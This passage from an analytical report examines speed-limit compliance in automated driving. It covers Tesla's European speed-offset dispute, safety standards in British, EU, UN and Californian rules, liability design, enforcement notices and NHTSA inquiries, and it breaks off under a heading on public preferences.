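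If the account is right, the modes are a poor way of following customers' values. An owner who wants to drive at exactly the limit, but otherwise normally, needs a separate control for speed. The modes also make it harder to say what the owner agreed to. Someone who sets a 15% margin can work out that the car may do 46 mph on a 40 mph road, whereas someone who selects Hurry has to watch the speedometer to learn how fast the car will go.

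### Two ways past the limit

Tesla does not offer these modes in Europe. InsideEVs reported that the European version had settings for a maximum speed and an offset instead. Two functions can take the car over the limit.

Speed Offset lets the driver choose a percentage above the speed limit that the car has detected. Until November 2026 the maximum was 50%. The Finnish transport regulator, Traficom (2026), explains that the car treats the higher speed as a ceiling and adjusts its speed below that to suit the situation, rather than holding the higher speed as it would on cruise control.

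Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's maximum speed to the flow of traffic. Traficom describes it as a function for places where the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. Tesla describes it more broadly in *Article 39*, its evidence file for European regulators, where the company asks that the car be allowed, "in certain cases", to drive at a speed that suits the surrounding traffic even if this exceeds the detected limit. Under Tesla's description, the car could follow traffic above the limit even when it has read the sign correctly.

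The customer sets the size of the offset. With Contextual Max Speed, the customer at most decides whether to use the function, and nearby drivers determine the speed.

Traficom reports two reasons for keeping the offset: the car may misread the limit and travel too slowly, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit may disrupt faster traffic.

| True limit | Limit the car detects | Ceiling with a 50% offset | Ceiling with a 10% offset |
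|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 80 km/h | 120 km/h | 88 km/h |

In the second row, the car has read the limit as too low, and a 50% offset almost makes up for the mistake. In the third, it has read the limit as too high, and the offset makes the mistake much worse. The offset also applies on every road where the car has read the limit correctly. A driver who notices that the car is going too slowly could instead press the accelerator, as Musk did on his test drive, which corrects that one mistake without raising the ceiling everywhere else. Misread signs are therefore a good reason to give drivers a quick way to correct the car, but a weak reason for a standing offset.

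Tesla has some evidence for the second reason. It randomly sampled 708 cases of European driving in which the car had exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of what it calls high-speed cases, the car was at or below the median speed of the traffic around it. In 99.9% of cases, it went no faster than the fastest vehicle nearby, which implies a single exception. If customers' cars behave the same way, they should not raise average speeds, unlike cars that add a margin to the average.

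But Tesla selected only moments when the car was already over the limit, so the result does not show how often the car speeds. Tesla also used other drivers as the standard. A car doing 70 km/h in a 50 zone passes the test if most nearby vehicles are doing 71. And Tesla presents the study as support for contextual speed, so it is not evidence about owners who choose a large offset.

### The European dispute

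On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved FSD after more than 18 months of testing. It stressed that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible and must always stay in control.

The approval used a European procedure for technology that existing rules do not allow. The main obstacle was UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which governs driver assistance systems. Under Article 39 of the EU's law on vehicle approval, a national authority can grant an exemption if the manufacturer shows that its system is at least as safe as the rules require. Other countries may then recognise the approval or wait for a vote by the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, which includes every member state.

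The vote would also affect manufacturers other than Tesla. Traficom explains that if the European Commission authorises the exemption, it must also adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. This would take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology. In a letter sent on 30 April, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, asked the Commission to use an open process for the policy decisions that would follow from the Dutch approval.

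Some governments recognised the approval without waiting. Lithuania was the first, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Denmark and Belgium had joined them by mid-June. An Estonian transport official quoted by Claims Journal said that speeding remained a concern, but that Estonia had approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility.

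The Swedish Transport Administration took the opposite view. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* describes a letter, obtained by Reuters, in which the administration opposed approval for EU roads unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits. The Swedish Transport Agency, not the administration, casts Sweden's vote, and it told reporters in June that it was still assessing the matter. Just Auto reports that, according to internal documents, the agency raised its own concerns with Tesla and RDW, including at a meeting on 4 June.

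Traficom had not decided either. It thought well of the system overall and said the system often made safer decisions than a human driver, but it noted that the offset "enables intentional speeding". Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist there, said that speeding is very common in Finland, so the assessment had to account for the possibility that it would be very common with this system too. On motorways the car cannot exceed 120 km/h, Finland's highest limit, so the offset makes the most difference on other roads, including streets where people walk and cycle.

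*Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026) reports that independent researchers told Reuters the safety statistics Tesla gave RDW to support the approval amounted to misleading marketing. Tesla reports that cars using FSD in North America had 40–69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather or time of day.

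RDW replied in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it had checked Tesla's analysis and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It added that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since April "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 km per car. At the American rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.15 deaths over the same distance, so a record without deaths would be likely even if the system were no safer than they are. The statement also does not define "relevant".

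None of these figures separates driving with an offset from driving without one, which is a bigger problem for the dispute about speed. FSD could be safer than manual driving on average and still be much more dangerous at 50% over the limit than at the limit.

The committee met in June but did not vote. On 29 September, before the committee's next discussion, ETSC published *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), which called on the Commission and member states to reject both speed functions. In an earlier letter to ministers, ETSC had objected that drivers could set the system, "by design", to help them exceed the speed limit.

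ETSC's legal claim is easier to support for Contextual Max Speed than for the offset. Tesla asked for an exemption to let the car exceed the detected limit to suit traffic, and Traficom lists contextual speed among the system's departures from current legislation. But Tesla's summary of its five exemption requests does not mention an offset set by the driver, and Traficom compares the offset to cruise control. If ETSC is right, the offset also needed an exemption.

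Germany accepted a compromise. On 6 October its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced that Tesla would limit the offset to 10%, and promised to push for quick approval across Europe. Germany had also objected to the name "Full Self-Driving", which it considered somewhat misleading. On 3 November RDW approved the changes, including a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the previous maximum offset was 50%, that the setting now returns to zero every time the car starts, and that other speed-related functions are off by default. RDW did not name these functions, but they presumably include Contextual Max Speed.

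RDW called these changes minor, but TechCentral.ie reports that France will not authorise the system as it stands. In early December, Jakobi (2026) reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that, according to a Commission letter, all the parties involved thought Tesla still had to make technical changes to resolve safety concerns before EU-wide approval. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. By then twelve EU states had recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy.

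The committee next meets on 15 December 2026. Bhattacharjee reports in *Tesla Faces Crucial Dec. 15 EU Vote on Self-Driving Tech* that the draft agenda lists the Dutch request "with possible vote", the Commission's first mention of a vote, and that no decision is guaranteed. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. If the committee rejects the request, the existing national approvals lapse after six months.

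### Does the driver's responsibility settle the matter?

Estonia argues that the government can accept a system that can speed because the driver is responsible for the car's speed. This explains who should pay the fine, but it does not mean that a company may offer any setting it likes as long as someone else is responsible for using it. The American owners who switched on rolling stops were also responsible for their cars, and Tesla still had to withdraw the function.

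The argument also gives no reason to prefer one maximum to another, because a driver is just as responsible at 50% over the limit as at 10%. If responsibility were all that mattered, Germany would have had no grounds for asking Tesla to lower the maximum. Anyone who thinks a 10% maximum is better than a 50% one accepts that a regulator may restrict what the driver can choose.

Cruise control gives Tesla a better argument. As Traficom points out, any car can exceed the limit, and cruise control will hold it at that speed. Few people blame the manufacturer when a driver sets cruise control to 140 km/h.

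With basic cruise control, a driver picks a speed for the road ahead, whereas an offset above the speed limit applies again at every new sign. Suppose someone sets a 50% offset on an empty road with an 80 km/h limit and then turns into a street with a limit of 30. The car can now go up to 45 km/h, although the driver may not have thought about that street when setting the offset. Resetting the offset after each trip keeps a forgotten setting from lasting for months, but it doesn't help when both roads are on the same trip.

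A high offset also makes the driver's job harder. Juhola describes active monitoring and intervention by the driver as the system's main way of managing risk. Traficom observes that a driver whose hands are off the wheel first has to put them back, possibly while the system is turning it. If this takes two seconds, the car travels 17 m at 30 km/h, 18 m at 33 km/h and 25 m at 45 km/h. So the 50% offset gave the driver much less room to correct a mistake, while the 10% offset changes little.

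Letting users break the rule may also make mistakes more likely. Traficom warns that a deep learning system may struggle in situations it has not been trained for, and it was concerned about drivers choosing speeds that are exceptionally high for the surroundings. If Tesla trains mainly on good driving, as it claims, the training data will contain few examples of driving past parked cars at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, so the owner's speed setting can take the car outside the training that was meant to make it safe.

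The appeal to responsibility is weakest for Contextual Max Speed, because the car takes its speed from surrounding traffic and nobody can defend that speed by saying the customer chose it. The law can still hold drivers responsible for the speed, as it does for the car's other mistakes.

### People who did not choose the setting

It is reasonable to let owners choose many of a car's settings, such as gentle acceleration or staying behind a lorry, because the consequences fall mostly on the people in the car. Speed is different because a faster car is more dangerous to people outside it, and a child crossing the street has no say in the car's settings. Legislators and road authorities set speed limits partly to protect such people from drivers who would rather go faster.

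If police tolerate small excesses over the speed limit to allow for inaccurate speedometers and human lapses, that tolerance does not cover an owner who deliberately selects a 10% offset from a menu. This would weaken the defence that the offset only allows what drivers already get away with.

The benefit to that owner is small. Over 10 km of clear road, driving at 55 km/h instead of 50 saves 65 seconds, and stopping at traffic lights will often reduce that saving. There is also little evidence that driving slightly slower than the surrounding traffic puts a car in danger.

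The best argument for allowing a small offset is that more people might then use a safer system. Tesla argues that parts of Regulation 171 limit usability and comfort, discouraging people from adopting a system that would improve road safety. Owners who find a strictly lawful car irritating may drive themselves instead, and many of them will speed.

Whether this justifies the offset depends on numbers that regulators could collect. Suppose that 50 of 100 owners would use a car that always kept to the limit, 80 would use one with a 10% offset, and the rest would drive manually. If each manual driver counts as 1 unit of risk and each user of the strictly lawful system as 0.7, the total without an offset is 50 × 0.7 + 50, or 85. With the offset, the total is 80r + 20, where r is the average risk of a user who has the option. The offset reduces total risk only if r is below about 0.81. If it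 attracted only five more owners, r would have to be below about 0.73, so even a small added danger from the extra speed would cancel the benefit.

Some objections to the setting do not depend on its effect on crashes. A powerful engine lets a car break the speed limit, but it also has lawful uses, such as climbing a hill with a heavy load. When a car has read the limit correctly, an offset only lets it go faster than the law allows. The offset's one clearly lawful use is to make up for a limit that the car has read as too low. A 50% offset could often do that, but a 10% offset hardly can, as the example of the 80 km/h road shows. The German compromise made the setting much less dangerous but also removed most of its lawful purpose. TechCentral.ie commented that under the new cap the car would still break the law, but only slightly.

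The compromise also leaves customers little of the choice. Tesla decided to offer a range from 0 to 50%, and its negotiations with the German government reduced the maximum to 10%. Owners choose a value within that range. People who walk or cycle on the same streets depend on their governments to represent them in a committee whose discussions, RDW notes, are confidential. The Swedish Transport Administration wants the range reduced to zero, which would mean owners could exceed the speed limit only when driving the car themselves.

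## Legal standards and who answers for a violation

If owners could exceed the speed limit only when driving the car themselves, there would always be someone to fine. In automated driving, nobody in the car is driving, so legislators have to decide how well the machine must drive and who is responsible when it doesn't meet that standard.

### Better than average, short of perfect

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally". Ministers must also publish a statement of safety principles to guide both these decisions and a yearly assessment of how authorised vehicles have performed. The principles must be designed to make roads safer overall and to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British law already holds human drivers to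 this standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

The government published a draft in June 2026. The Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or capable but careless. Suppose careful people do 90% of all driving and have 2 crashes per million miles, while everyone else has 22. The average is then 4. An automated car with 3 crashes per million miles would crash 25% less often than the average driver but still more often than a careful one. Waymo compares its cars with average drivers. In this example, a reduction as large as the 82% it reports would meet both standards, but a company with a smaller reduction could meet only the average-driver standard.

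The standard also allows for some collisions, and the department calls it unrealistic to expect none. The Law Commissions had earlier considered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault for a crash, and safer than the average driver. When the previous government proposed the first, 56% of respondents to its consultation supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics still find that standard unambitious for a machine that never tires. Industry respondents reply that nobody has defined or measured a higher one, and the department agrees. It also expects a higher standard to delay the cars and their safety benefits.

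Officials have found "careful and competent" driving hard to define, so they describe it through behaviour: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to road conditions. For its assessment of automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, more concretely defines a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An examiner would presumably fail many of the drivers Waymo recorded speeding, so this standard is an injunctive norm that common practice does not lower.

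The department assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be just as safe. Machines can also fail in ways that driving examiners don't look for. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Pony.AI test car whose driving system shut down in 2021 because of a tiny rounding error. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

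The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The draft contains ten principles, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that ministers plan to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, so the wording could still change.

### European and American standards

A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving has nearly the same wording as the British Act. It requires an automated car to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". The Department for Transport expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

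The EU's own regulation on fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it drives in. It also forbids "unreasonable risk", which it defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable service. This compares the system with people as they actually drive, so the standard is closer to the average driver. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one death per 500 million km, about a quarter of the American rate for human drivers.

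American states mostly apply their ordinary traffic codes to automated cars, and some add conditions for a permit. Since 2018, a company that wants to charge for driverless rides in California has had to certify that its cars can comply with all the rules of the road, which few human drivers consistently do. But some of those rules are open-ended. California requires drivers to go no faster than is reasonable or prudent for the conditions, for example, and a court applying that rule has to imagine a sensible driver much like the one in British law.

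| Source of the standard | What it requires | Average or ideal driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2024 Act | Legal driving, at least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Better than average, short of ideal |
| Draft UN regulation | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Better than average, short of ideal |
| EU regulation of 2022 | Compliance with traffic rules, and no more risk than manual driving | Ideal for obeying rules, roughly average for risk |
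| California's traffic code and permits | Ability to comply with every rule of the road | Ideal for fixed rules, a reasonable driver for open ones |

Common practice is not a defence in any of these texts. A developer whose system copies ordinary drivers could meet the EU's risk test but still fail its legality test.

### Who answers

The human supervising a driver-assistance system is responsible for its violations. When it opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD, NHTSA (2025) wrote that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic law.

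Automated driving moves this responsibility to a company, but which company varies by country and state. Britain's Act protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and makes the company that obtained the authorisation answer to regulators. A 2017 Texas law treated the owner of the automated driving system as its operator under traffic law. California holds the manufacturer responsible. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), says in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* that this is because the manufacturer is the one who can correct the behaviour.

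Currently, the same company often makes, owns and operates a robotaxi. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Popular Science that this may not last. One company could develop the driving system, another install it and a third buy the cars. If the buyer then skipped a software update and a car ran a red light, Groveman's reasoning would no longer lead to a single responsible company.

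### Negligence for a computer driver

Someone injured by a car who sues a human driver for compensation usually has to show negligence, meaning that the driver took less care than a reasonable person would have. If they sue the manufacturer instead, they usually have to show that the product was defective, which for a driving system can mean paying experts to examine its software.

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), law professor William Widen and vehicle-safety specialist Philip Koopman proposed a simpler approach, in which the law would recognise a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver and hold the manufacturer liable for its negligence. If a driverless car ran a red light and hit a cyclist, the cyclist would have to show that the light was red and that a human who did the same would have been negligent. This would be especially useful for a car that learned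 by imitation, because there may be no particular line of code at fault. The company's good record elsewhere would not excuse it, just as years of careful driving do not excuse a person who runs a red light.

One objection is that a human standard can be too low for a machine. Suppose a child steps out 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 35 m to stop, but a machine that reacts in half a second needs about 21 m. If a software fault delays the machine's reaction by a second and the car hits the child, the machine has still driven no worse than a reasonable human. A court could ask what a reasonable driver with the car's abilities would have done, but then it would no longer be applying the human standard.

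Manufacturers could object that the standard is too high, because machines and people make different mistakes. A fleet might prevent many crashes that human drivers would have had, yet cause a few that almost any person would have avoided. Its manufacturer would pay for the crashes it caused and get no credit for those it prevented. This is a weaker objection, since human drivers get no credit for the crashes they avoid either, and a manufacturer that prevents many crashes will have fewer claims to pay.

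The proposal also depends on what courts consider reasonable. If jurors think driving 5 mph over the limit is normal, a company whose car does the same might not be found negligent. But in many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence or as evidence of it, so the company could not rely on the argument that everybody speeds.

### What liability pays a company to do

*When Engineering Meets Economics*, by Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, compares two ways of controlling a driver. Behaviour-based control checks what the driver did, while outcome-based control rewards or penalises the result. The distinction comes from agency theory, which studies how an employer can get good work from someone whose effort is hard to see, either by monitoring or by paying for results. The paper classes imitation learning as behaviour-based and reinforcement learning as outcome-based. In law, a traffic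 ticket penalises behaviour, and a duty to compensate victims attaches a cost to an outcome.

Liability comes in two main forms. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays for that harm only if it took less care than the law required. The invented figures below show why the choice matters. They assume that the law requires as much care as a careful human driver would take.

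| Safety achieved | Cost of safety per car | Expected harm per car | Company's total under strict liability | Company's total under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Equal to a careful human | $200 | $500 | $700 | $200 |
| Better than a careful human | $400 | $200 | $600 | $400 |

Under strict liability, a company that minimises its own costs will choose the safest car, which also has the lowest total of safety costs and harm. Under negligence, it will make the car only as safe as a careful human, because spending another $200 would save it nothing. Victims bear the remaining $500 of harm. A court could fix this by requiring the care shown in the last row, but it would have to know that such care was possible and worth its cost.

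Strict liability also has a drawback. It costs the company $600 per car instead of $200, so the cars will probably be more expensive and more people will keep driving themselves. Di and colleagues describe models in which the liability rule affects when companies launch automated cars, how many people buy them, and how safe the cars are. The rule that makes automated cars safest might therefore not be the best one for overall road safety.

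Neither form of liability does much to deter violations that rarely hurt anybody. If a car rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction, the expected harm is close to zero, and so are the expected damages. Di and colleagues count stopping at a stop sign among the tasks that suit behaviour-based control, because it is easy to specify in advance what the driver should do. To enforce such rules, a state needs some equivalent of the traffic ticket.

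### California's notices of noncompliance

Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not write a ticket, because California issued tickets for moving violations only to human drivers. Since 1 July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has let police issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance instead.

California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out how alleged traffic violations by autonomous vehicles are reported. After a traffic stop, the officer may tell the car's remote operator to expect a notice, and then leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers. If there was no stop, the officer sends the notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous.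 A manufacturer that fails to do so may lose its permit or have it restricted.

The DMV then reviews the incident and may request video and other data from the car. The notice carries no fine or penalty points. If the manufacturer cannot correct the problem or the violations continue, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit. In Popular Science, Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the system to power plant regulation, where a breach begins a negotiation between a company and its regulator that can end in a shutdown.

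Under the new rules, the DMV can also order a company to run a smaller fleet, operate for shorter hours, use fewer kinds of road or put a human on board. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and the California State Assembly counts just two companies that the DMV took action against. One was Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. Cruise lost its permit following claims that it had misrepresented the crash to officials.

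### Do the notices change anything?

Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San José State University, said in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* that the rules would force companies to improve. But state senator Dave Cortese thought they might not change much in the short term.

There seems to be no public count of notices for the first months. A count alone would be hard to interpret, because police had no clear way to record such violations before July and there is no earlier rate for comparison. The number would also rise as fleets grew or as officers got used to the form. Notices per million miles, broken down by type of violation, would be much more informative. Companies have begun sending the state regular data, with monthly reports from 26 August and the first quarterly reports due by 30 September, according to California DMV's *Reporting Requirements*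 (2026). These reports cover events such as system failures and cars stranded in traffic, which are different from traffic violations.

Parking tickets, the nearest comparison, do carry fines. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) gives the figures for San Francisco.

| Period | Waymo's parking tickets | Tickets per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 |
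| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 |
| 1 January to 19 July 2026 | 4,131 | 144 |

The fines did not stop Waymo's parking violations. Its service grew a great deal over this period, so each car did not necessarily park worse. The fines since January 2025 come to nearly $1 million, or about $120 a ticket, which a large company may treat as a cost of picking up passengers.

Permit restrictions have a much larger effect. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could drive at speed into freeway lanes closed for construction. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cause was a failure to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The second explanation is a ranking problem of the kind rulebooks are meant to settle. Waymo temporarily stopped using freeways.

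On 17 November, the DMV banned Waymo's cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The company then paused freeway driving across the United States, which it had allowed in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It is unclear whether police notices contributed to the order. If they did, they mattered because they helped the DMV decide where the cars may drive.

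### Two federal inquiries into Tesla

NHTSA can act against a pattern of violations by treating it as a possible safety defect. On 7 October 2025, it opened investigation PE25012 into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The agency had reports of 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths.

| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports filed under a federal order | Media reports |
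|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to respond properly to a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering or crossing into opposing lanes, or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints appear in more than one row. In at least some of the red-light cases, the car seems to have stopped fully and then driven on while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action. This may point to something about that intersection, such as how the car read its signals. The opening documents do not establish a cause or attribute the violations to human driving in the training data.

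The incidents also do not show how often violations occur. Most owners who see their car make a mistake probably never report it, and many of the 2.9 million vehicles may seldom use FSD. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with the system engaged, which would help in calculating a rate. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports.

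The human supervisor is legally responsible for all these violations, but NHTSA is also examining whether the car's manoeuvres were so unexpected that the driver had no chance to supervise them. It asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Holding the driver responsible will do little to prevent similar crashes if the car turns into oncoming traffic with half a second's warning.

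It is unclear how far PE25012 has progressed since that request. It is easy to confuse with a separate investigation that NHTSA upgraded in March 2026. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the upgraded investigation concerns how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust.

The second inquiry concerns Tesla's robotaxis. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that the vehicles exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones, and on 9 October the agency opened a review covering about 1,000 of them. NHTSA (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the petitioner supplied links to three videos. The review will decide only whether to grant the petition for an investigation, so the allegation remains unproven. Because the petition concerns automated driving, Tesla could not answer it by saying that a driver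 chose the speed.

### Can a machine obey too well?

Lawmakers wrote speed limits for human drivers, and police enforce them loosely. One could argue that officials allow for this when they set limits, so an engineer who wants traffic to move at 30 mph posts a limit of 25. A car that never exceeds 25 would then drive more slowly than the engineer intended.

If officials think this way, they could set a separate limit of 30 for automated cars. That would be better than letting each company guess how much speeding they secretly want, since the speeds officers tolerate vary by town and no legislature has voted for them. Tolerances meant for human lapses also make little sense for machines.

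Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Popular Science that automated vehicles should be "treated like any other licensed driver". This is a fair starting point for deciding whether a violation occurred, but it becomes awkward when equal treatment includes the leniency that police show human drivers. A company that knows officers ignore the first 5 mph over the speed limit could program every car to drive that much faster.

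Penalties designed for people also work badly for machines. Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and police catch one violation in 1,000. Each violation costs a driver 20 cents on average. If automated cars' records revealed every violation, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each committed ten small violations a day would owe $2 million a day. Keeping the average penalty the same would mean cutting the fine to 20 cents. A legislature might well want a stronger deterrent, but it would have to choose a new amount.

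If the law penalises every excess, however brief, a car has to aim slightly below the speed limit because its actual speed varies around its target. With a standard deviation of 0.5 km/h, for example, it must aim for about 48.5 km/h to stay within a limit of 50 km/h 99.9% of the time. A tolerance of 1 or 2 km/h for errors in measurement and control would remove the need for this margin without permitting deliberate speeding.

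A machine can also obey only the rules it detects. A school-zone limit may apply only at certain hours or while lights are flashing, and a car that fails to detect the lights will speed even though nobody chose that. A reasonable standard would allow no tolerance when a company has chosen to exceed a limit, and would judge mistakes by how often a careful and competent driver would make them.

To apply this distinction, regulators need to know what the car detected and what it planned to do. If its records show that it read a limit of 25 mph and planned to drive at 30, the speeding was part of its design. If they show that it misread the limit as 35, it made an error of perception. NHTSA has asked Tesla for this kind of information about signals and lane markings. An end-to-end network may not produce such a record unless its engineers build one in, because it can act without outputting the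 limit it has read.

Loose enforcement also lets police overlook sensible violations, such as crossing a solid line to give a cyclist room. If regulators hold automated cars to the exact wording of the law, legislators will have to add exceptions for such cases.

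## Asking the public which behaviour is acceptable

Before legislators add exceptions to the traffic code for automated cars, they need some idea of which exceptions people would accept. Researchers and companies have asked the public such questions through surveys, votes and organised discussions. The answers depend heavily on whom they ask and how they count the replies.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

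Driving records alone cannot show which behaviour is acceptable. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that people can be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe, so engineers cannot infer from either what a machine ought to do. He also gives three reasons to distrust preferences inferred from behaviour: people choose things that harm them, some want to harm or restrict others, and those with few opportunities often learn to want less. For example, parents who keep their children indoors because cars race down the street leave no record of wanting slower traffic.

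Gabriel argues that finding the correct moral theory would not solve the problem either, because reasonable people would still disagree with it and encoding it would impose it on them. He looks instead for principles that people with different values could accept as fair. One route is to start from what they already agree on, such as basic human rights. Another is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. A third is to let people discuss the principles and vote on them.

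Behind the veil, someone choosing a speed for the residential street with a 30 km/h limit would not know whether they would be the driver or a child on the pavement, so they would be unlikely to choose 45 km/h. But the thought experiment doesn't produce a single number. A person who wanted the best average outcome might choose 30 km/h, while one who prioritised whoever had most to lose might choose 20 km/h.

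People who disagree about values may also disagree about which procedures are fair, which is a difficulty for Gabriel. Somebody has to decide who may vote and by which rule, and holding another vote on that raises the same question again. Gabriel acknowledges this regress and replies that there is probably no perfect way to turn individual views into a collective one, but people can compare the proposed methods in open discussion and support those that hold up best. Elections face the same regress, but people who dislike a result usually still accept that it counts.

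### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. Their example for self-driving cars is the rules of the road. Preferences serve as evidence about which norms would be suitable. If a survey found that most drivers want to do 38 km/h, the negotiators would learn that a 30 km/h rule makes most drivers go slower than they want, but the survey would not set the car's speed.

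This requires less than general agreement about values. A cyclist and a commuter, for example, only have to agree on how a car should behave on the street they share. The negotiators can also give some people more say than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people most directly affected by a harm, who tend to know more about it, and in some cases giving them a veto.

However, the parties might never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow the norms people would agree to if they negotiated. They add that people can use separate systems where doing so does little harm to others, and that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on one scale for comparing everyone's interests.

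Separate systems are little help on a street, where a fast car can harm other people. Relying on hypothetical agreement gives a lot of power to whoever works out what people would have agreed to, and a carmaker might well reach a different answer from a parent. The point about a common scale is more convincing, since Germany and Tesla settled on a 10% maximum for the speed offset without agreeing on what a minute of a driver's time is worth.

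### Should experts decide instead?

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the case for letting affected people, rather than ethics experts, decide. One argument is that crowds are better at finding the right answer. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 13 voters is right 77% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

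If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Drivers also don't judge independently, since they pick up the same beliefs from one another, such as that going with the flow is safer than obeying the limit. Steingrüber and Baum add that a panel of experts could appeal to the Condorcet jury theorem too. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which proponents of a vote may not want to assume.

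Steingrüber and Baum find an argument about coercion more promising. If nobody can prove that a rule is correct, forcing it on people may be illegitimate unless they had a say in it. The argument applies well to driving, because a pedestrian cannot opt out of meeting a company's cars. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?*, likewise think that developers must be able to justify a system to the people it affects. Steingrüber and Baum still doubt that a purely democratic method is enough. In one hybrid they describe, the public says which considerations matter, and experts add missing ones or veto some of the public's choices.

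### What people want from other people's cars

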